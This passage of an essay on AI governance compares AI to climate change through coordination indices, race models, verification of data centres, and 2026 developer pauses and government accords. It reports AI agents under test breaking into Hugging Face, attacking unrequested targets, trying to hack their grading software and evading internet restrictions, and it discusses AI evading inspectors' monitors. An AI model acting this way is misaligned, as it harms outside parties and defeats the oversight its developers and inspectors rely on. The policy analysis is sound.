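| Each actor's choice harms others | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Each does better by defecting, whatever others do | 100 | 10,000 |
| All would be better off if all cooperated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Agreements are hard to enforce | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Index | 1,000 | 3,981 |

Dasdan multiplies the five grades and takes the fifth root to get the index. The climate grades multiply to 10¹⁵, which gives an index of 1,000. The AI grades multiply to 10¹⁸, which gives 3,981. By his own index, then, AI is about four times as hard as climate change, a difference of less than one order of magnitude. The ratio depends on his choice to make each grade ten times the one below it, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. If each grade were double the one below, AI would be only 1.5 times as hard.

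The grades are Dasdan's own judgments, and AI scores higher than climate change on only two of them. He thinks the temptation to defect is extreme because a country or company that falls behind in transformative AI may never recover. He also considers enforcement impossible, since developers can copy software and hide training. For today's AI competition he lowers two grades and writes that the index is then about 1,000, the same as for climate change, but his formula gives 1,585.

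Other people could reasonably grade AI differently. Dasdan gives nuclear rivalry a low grade for the number of actors because few states are involved, but few developers work at the frontier of AI either. If AI got the same low grade, its index would fall to 1,585. If enforcement were also graded as very difficult rather than impossible, the index would fall to 1,000, the same as climate change's.

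Bank runs also score 1,000, although deposit insurance has largely stopped ordinary savers from starting them. Dasdan replies that insurance removed one of the five conditions, since insured savers gain nothing by rushing to withdraw. That is a good explanation, but it makes the score much less important than whether someone can remove a condition, however severe the others are.

### Few developers and a narrow supply of chips

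AI is clearly easier to govern than climate change in one way, since far fewer people have to agree. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, compares billions of emitters with a handful of AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter.

These companies also depend on a narrow supply chain. A few firms design the most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes why this makes computing power convenient to regulate. Large training runs are detectable because they use a lot of electricity. Governments can deny people access to chips, and regulators can count the operations that a training run requires. Algorithms are harder to detect, restrict or measure.

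Even a small group has to want limits on AI before it will agree to them. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. Companies want to release products, and the governments best placed to restrain them fear driving innovation abroad. Chesterman also argued that those with the greatest interest in regulation have the least leverage. Most other countries could be harmed by AI but have little say over how companies build it.

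Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, adds that private firms now decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. International bodies are poorly suited to deal with them. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to keeping their technology laws consistent with human rights, but only called on companies to respect those rights.

Chesterman acknowledges that states are still powerful. American export controls have limited other countries' access to advanced chips, and China's campaign against its own technology companies cut their value by trillions of dollars between 2020 and 2023. So states mainly lack the willingness to govern AI rather than the power, and their willingness can change with an election. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on some advanced models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model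 behaves), but the Trump administration declined to enforce those controls.

The advantage of having few actors to govern may not last either. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated. The climate essay quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that preventing dangerous development gets harder as the number of developers grows, so societies should also prepare to absorb some of the harm.

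### The prize for being first

A country that keeps polluting for another year gets a year of cheap energy, but an AI developer may believe that being first will give it a permanent lead. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) argues that this belief keeps AI a prisoners' dilemma, whereas climate change turns into an assurance game as the damage mounts. This is too optimistic about climate change because the blog's model has only two players. Each bears much of the damage from its own pollution, while a real country bears a small share.

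But act65 also raises a strong objection to the claim about AI: the prize is worth having only if the winner can control what it builds. Suppose two developers each get 40 if both go slowly. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing, unless the racer loses control of its system, in which case each loses 200. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning, but the risk of losing control is 10 percentage points higher.

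| Risk of losing control if one races | Rival goes slowly: race / go slowly | Rival races: race / go slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 / 40 | 0 / −20 |
| 30% | 10 / 40 | −50 / −60 |

When the risk is 10 per cent, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, and each gets 0 instead of the 40 they would each get if both went slowly. When the risk is 30 per cent, each prefers to go slowly as long as the other does too. Each still does better by racing if the other races, so they need some way to reassure each other. The dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk passes 20 per cent.

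Scientific evidence could do more to slow AI development than it has done to cut emissions. A government that fully accepts climate science still bears only a fraction of the damage from its own emissions. A developer that loses control of its system may lose everything, so good evidence that the risk of this was 30 per cent rather than 10 per cent would give it a selfish reason to slow down. However, each developer may think itself more careful than the others and assume that the higher figure applies only to its rivals.

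Experts currently agree more about what to study than about how large the risk is. For example, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic. Climate policy had similar gaps. The Resources essay cites the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for strong policy, not for waiting. But that argument is harder to accept when caution means giving up a lot, as it would for a developer that expects a huge reward.

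The lack of a substitute makes general AI systems harder to give up than fossil fuels. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* points out that renewables are now cheaper than fossil fuels. The climate essay observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, although they did power the hospitals. Hospitals work just as well on solar power. Specialised AI systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, could supply some of the medical benefits of general AI, but they can't do the wide range of office work that investors are paying for.

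### Checking chips and data centres

Two rival countries that would both prefer to go slowly still each need to know that the other isn't training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declarations about its large data centres are true, and that it has no large undeclared collections of chips.

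Suppose a country declares that a data centre only answers users' questions with an approved model. Inspectors could combine several of the proposed methods:

1. They count the chips and seal the servers.
2. A device on the network cable records a fingerprint of the traffic, so the operator can't change its story later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches such a device for the line between a data centre and the outside world.
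3. They choose pieces of the declared work at random and repeat them on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results differ, something is wrong.
4. They use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did in total, and check that the declared work accounts for all of it.

Random checks can be very effective. If 1 per cent of the pieces are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a false piece when they repeat it, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code designed to fool such tests as an unsolved problem. Checking by electrical measurement is also at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from one model of Nvidia chip, with episodes of training hidden among declared work for users.

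Ansari reviewed twenty hardware methods and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who were trying to hide their training runs. False alarms would be a problem even with honest operators. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of training runs and 5 per cent of other jobs, it will correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs.

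Another proposal is to build meters into the chips. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would use up an allowance as the chip worked and stop it when the allowance ran out. Each block would need 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Nobody has built a working prototype, and the blocks would have to withstand tampering by a government with the chips in its own buildings. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to insist on the meters.

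The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, finding that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The estimate is shorter partly because the proposed scheme would install separate devices in data centres and send the sensitive calculations to a jointly checked facility, rather than wait for new chips. The report predicts much more political resistance to checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

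Some methods need little new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using intelligence agencies, although it is unclear how well these would work against a small, loyal team. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres are hard to find. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also allow limits on the connections between chips. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so slow connections could prevent training while existing services kept running.

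The political obstacle is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described for arms control. An inspector who can see exactly what a data centre is doing might also be able to steal the model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that concerns about access, verification and relative advantage will complicate the AI dialogue between the United States and China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two governments to use that dialogue to prepare verification measures.

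This suggests that Dasdan's grade of "extreme" for enforcement is too high. The verification methods aren't ready, but nobody has shown that they can't work. Verification only solves part of the problem, though. Governments can measure each other's emissions fairly well, but they still free-ride.

### A hazard that can look for gaps

Unlike carbon dioxide, a highly capable AI system might look for gaps in a monitoring network if it had goals that the network obstructed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand such a system. It might write code that passed the inspectors' tests, or find a flaw in the software of their meters. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test show that this concern isn't only about hypothetical future systems.

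An air-monitoring station built in 1990 can still detect CFCs today because the gas hasn't changed, but a test that catches today's AI models may miss later ones. Inspectors would have to keep improving their methods just to remain as effective.

AI systems still need chips and electricity, and inspectors can use AI too. Physical limits, such as a cable that can't carry enough data for large-scale training, are also harder to get around than limits set in software. No treaty has tried such measures, so nobody knows how well they would work. If developers build systems that can deliberately evade control, that ability is the strongest reason to consider AI harder to govern than climate change. Today's models could still be easier to govern, because only a small number of developers build them.

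### How much a few cases can prove

Suppose we studied eight past technologies and found that people regained control of six. Even if the eight were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 97 per cent. If we scored each case yes or no on Ojanen's eight attributes, there would be 256 possible combinations. With so few cases, we can nearly always find some attribute that seems to explain why one ended well and another badly.

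Researchers also choose and describe cases after they know the result. That may be why people credit the Montreal Protocol to substitutes that were only partly ready in 1987. A fairer test would give someone only the facts known in 1987 and ask for a prediction. Dasdan's test of his five conditions has a similar weakness. He reports that all ten of his cases meet every condition, but he chose them as examples of failed coordination and left out the ozone layer. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, so at least one of the conditions didn't hold there. Including such a case would have tested his theory better, and the theory might well have passed.

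Survivorship bias is especially a problem for the worst disasters, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it. Survival can therefore look more reassuring than it is. For instance, if the chance of an all-out nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one until 2026. Eighty-one years without such a war would be decent evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year, but only weak evidence against 1 per cent.

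People's fears may be biased in the other direction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the psychologist Tali Sharot's finding that people tend to be optimistic about their own lives and pessimistic about society. The post suggests that some of the alarm about AI may come from this pessimism. Neither bias shows how large the risk is. People survive industrial accidents and cyberattacks and can record them, so this history is evidence about similar failures of AI. The fact that humans have not gone extinct is weaker evidence about the worst case, because no one would be left to record an extinction.

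## Attempts to slow the AI race together

An AI developer may want to take more precautions but fear falling behind its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small model of this problem. Companies and governments have since tried several ways of slowing down, and the model helps explain why most of their promises have been weak.

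### The race model

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

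A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its hostility towards the rival. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with a hostility of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If hostility is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30 per cent chance of a payoff of 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60 per cent chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is worth about the same, so it has no reason to overtake. The risk of disaster is then 40 per cent. If hostility is 1, the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success and would take almost any risk to win. The leader has to cut its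 safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 70 per cent.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 2, so a difference in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Hostility | Risk if teams know no capabilities, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
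| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters far more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. If capability varies between 0 and 5 and hostility is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

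More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, because a team that can't tell it is behind has no special reason to take risks. This result depends on the strong assumptions that teams choose their safety levels once, at the same moment, and can't make binding agreements or watch each other's precautions.

The result may change if developers can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in this model, presumably because a firm can't tell whether its rival is holding back and so can't reward it for doing so.

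The race model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that each increase in safety slows development by the same amount. If customers preferred safer models, or several companies could share the market, the pressure to neglect safety would be weaker. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores shrinking the prize by having developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profits.

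A little experimental evidence supports the idea that trailing teams take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. But these findings come from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, and an unsafe choice in the game endangered only the player who made it.

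### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required. The original promise had an exception for extreme emergencies but otherwise didn't depend on what rivals did. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, and the company could rewrite it.

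Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the commitment to pause and would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the race model behaves in roughly the same way, taking only as much care as its lead allows. The change led to criticism but no penalty.

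Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that voluntary restraint can still spread. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, according to Amodei, those companies become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top".

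If he is right, a company that abandons a popular safety practice will lose some of the people it wants to hire, even without a treaty. But this pressure works best for practices that are inexpensive compared with good engineers, and a long pause is expensive. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence in order to set an example, which induces others to race.

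### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admits that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

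*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI responded by pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic, which had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares that August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag. Drivers then slow down and don't overtake because officials punish those who disobey. Siegler noted that the comparison is imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement.

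In September OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company later wrote that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

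These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, that no company ever stops while others continue. After an incident, a developer has selfish reasons to stop, since it might lose control of its next model, face lawsuits or attract regulators. But these reasons are strongest for the company that had the incident. Its rivals can carry on, and the company itself decides when it is safe to resume.

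On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which didn't follow a particular incident. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a vast collection of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January.

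Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter essay, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody else saw the original schedule or will see training begin. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the documents for its stock market listing, and released new models in September and November.

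The disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. It doesn't show that the delay is large. If METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, doubles every 131 days, it grows by about 25 per cent in six weeks. A rival that didn't wait would gain about that much on Anthropic.

### Open letters and a three-step plan

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading developer announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

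Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers could now use an extra year or two well, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying. This is reasonable for technical research, but governments could have used a 2023 pause to train inspectors and write laws, which takes years and doesn't require a dangerous model.

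Support for slowing down grew inside the industry in 2026. Employees of frontier developers called for it in July in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models across the industry. Then, in September, Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check safety practices and report incidents.
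2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. The other steps depend on other people. Amodei also notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. An agreement between competitors to release new products more slowly can closely resemble a cartel.

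Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. None of the three committed to slowing down in his reply.

Evaluators inside a company could solve part of the problem OpenAI complained about, though they don't slow the company down either. If both companies let in evaluators they trust, each can learn whether the other is taking precautions. This information seems more helpful than knowing who is ahead, and the original race model leaves it out.

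Some people doubt the companies' motives. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation published by EconoTimes, asks in its headline whether the call is "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". It could be both. As with DuPont and CFCs, a commercial motive doesn't make restraint worthless, and companies may be more likely to keep promises that also suit them. But such a motive does give outsiders a reason to check that the rules reduce danger and not just competition.

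### What governments have agreed

Governments first discussed these risks together at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could do serious harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company could set its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

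The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a one-page document that President Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control, in which each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor and appoints an independent board committee to read the reports. The accord is voluntary, with no agency to supervise the companies, no penalty for ignoring it and no detailed standards for what the auditors should test.

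Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits, so she has an interest in strict standards for her competitors, but it is a good question, because a company that hires and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies undertook to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Anyone can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but a company could meet all of them without slowing the training of its next model.

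The administration also set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate policy. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the group is considering how existing liability law could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them. Liability makes carelessness more expensive for every company within reach of American courts, but it works less well for catastrophes because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

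Some American states have passed laws that companies can't withdraw from as they can from a pledge. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has added an audit requirement. The fines are small, though. The main duties in California's law apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than they take in each day. The California and New York laws also let developers choose how fast they develop AI.

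State laws don't apply to developers in Beijing. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and a Chinese one that calls it "AI".

When Trump and Xi met in China in November, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

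So neither country has promised to slow down, and neither would face a penalty if the talks ended. They could still reduce the danger by becoming less hostile to each other. In the race model with two teams that know each other's capabilities, cutting hostility from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42 to 23 per cent without any agreement on safety. We shouldn't take these percentages literally, but a government has less reason to take risks when it is less afraid of a rival's success.

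### Two proposals from November 2026

On 30 November, the day he announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei set out principles for a federal law. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety improved.

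| | White House Accord | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be bound | Six companies | Developers that agree | All developers at or near the frontier |
| Who would check | Auditors hired by each company | Not stated | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
| What a violator would face | Nothing | Not stated | An order blocking training or release |
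| Limit on pace | None | Thresholds of capability | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and safety standards that rise with capability |

OpenAI suggests setting its thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and a better model has a lower one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

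OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures. In the original race model this would be a mistake, because rivals would learn how far ahead or behind they are, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it might help. Publication would be more useful if other companies did the same and had agreed how to respond, for example by waiting once any of them reached a threshold.

Amodei's proposed wait would limit how quickly AI systems can be used to build better AI systems. After training a model much more capable than earlier ones, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the time would let human researchers study the new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with exemptions for safety and security research.

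The wait would matter most if AI became very fast at building its own successors. A 90-day wait would limit it to about four successors a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic's 14-day version would allow 26, so it is useful mainly as a rehearsal.

But a developer might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to trigger it. A law could prevent this by counting the total gain since the last wait, which again requires a reliable measure of capability. Someone would also have to decide which research counts as safety work, a decision Anthropic makes for itself.

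Of these proposals, Amodei's law comes closest to solving the free-rider problem within the United States, because it would bind unwilling competitors and penalize violations. So far, he has only proposed it in an essay. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that comply to remain liable if they fail to take reasonable care.

### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI does harm if the technology is as beneficial as its developers expect. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point a year later means 6 million more deaths.

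The reply is that an AI catastrophe could kill far more people than a delay would. With some 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay that leads to 6 million deaths is worth it if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points. But a delay doesn't automatically produce even this small reduction. If companies spend the year making their models more capable by other means, or if careless developers catch up with careful ones, people lose the benefits without becoming any safer.

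A more common objection is that China would catch up. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. He prefers to slow down moderately while keeping advanced chips from China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and says it has other ways to slow China down.

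Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this underestimates the time needed. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

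The disagreement is mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If it takes a year, the United States might be able to slow down alone. If it takes ten, no plausible lead would be long enough, and the country would have to either reach an agreement or risk building advanced AI before it is safe. Racing also makes that agreement harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would encourage secrecy, divert resources from safety research and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research.

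Critics also warn that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading laboratories just as many others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has similarly warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

Whether a slowdown entrenches the leading companies depends on who has to slow down. The companies behind them gain ground if only the leaders wait, but requiring everyone to pass expensive tests favors the largest companies, which can most easily afford them. Amodei's principles would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a small firm would avoid the cost until it had almost caught up.

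In the race model, fewer competitors usually means less danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites another model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed. But neither model includes the harm that two or three companies could do with so much power. A government that accepted a more concentrated industry for the sake of safety would need to be strong enough to control the remaining companies.
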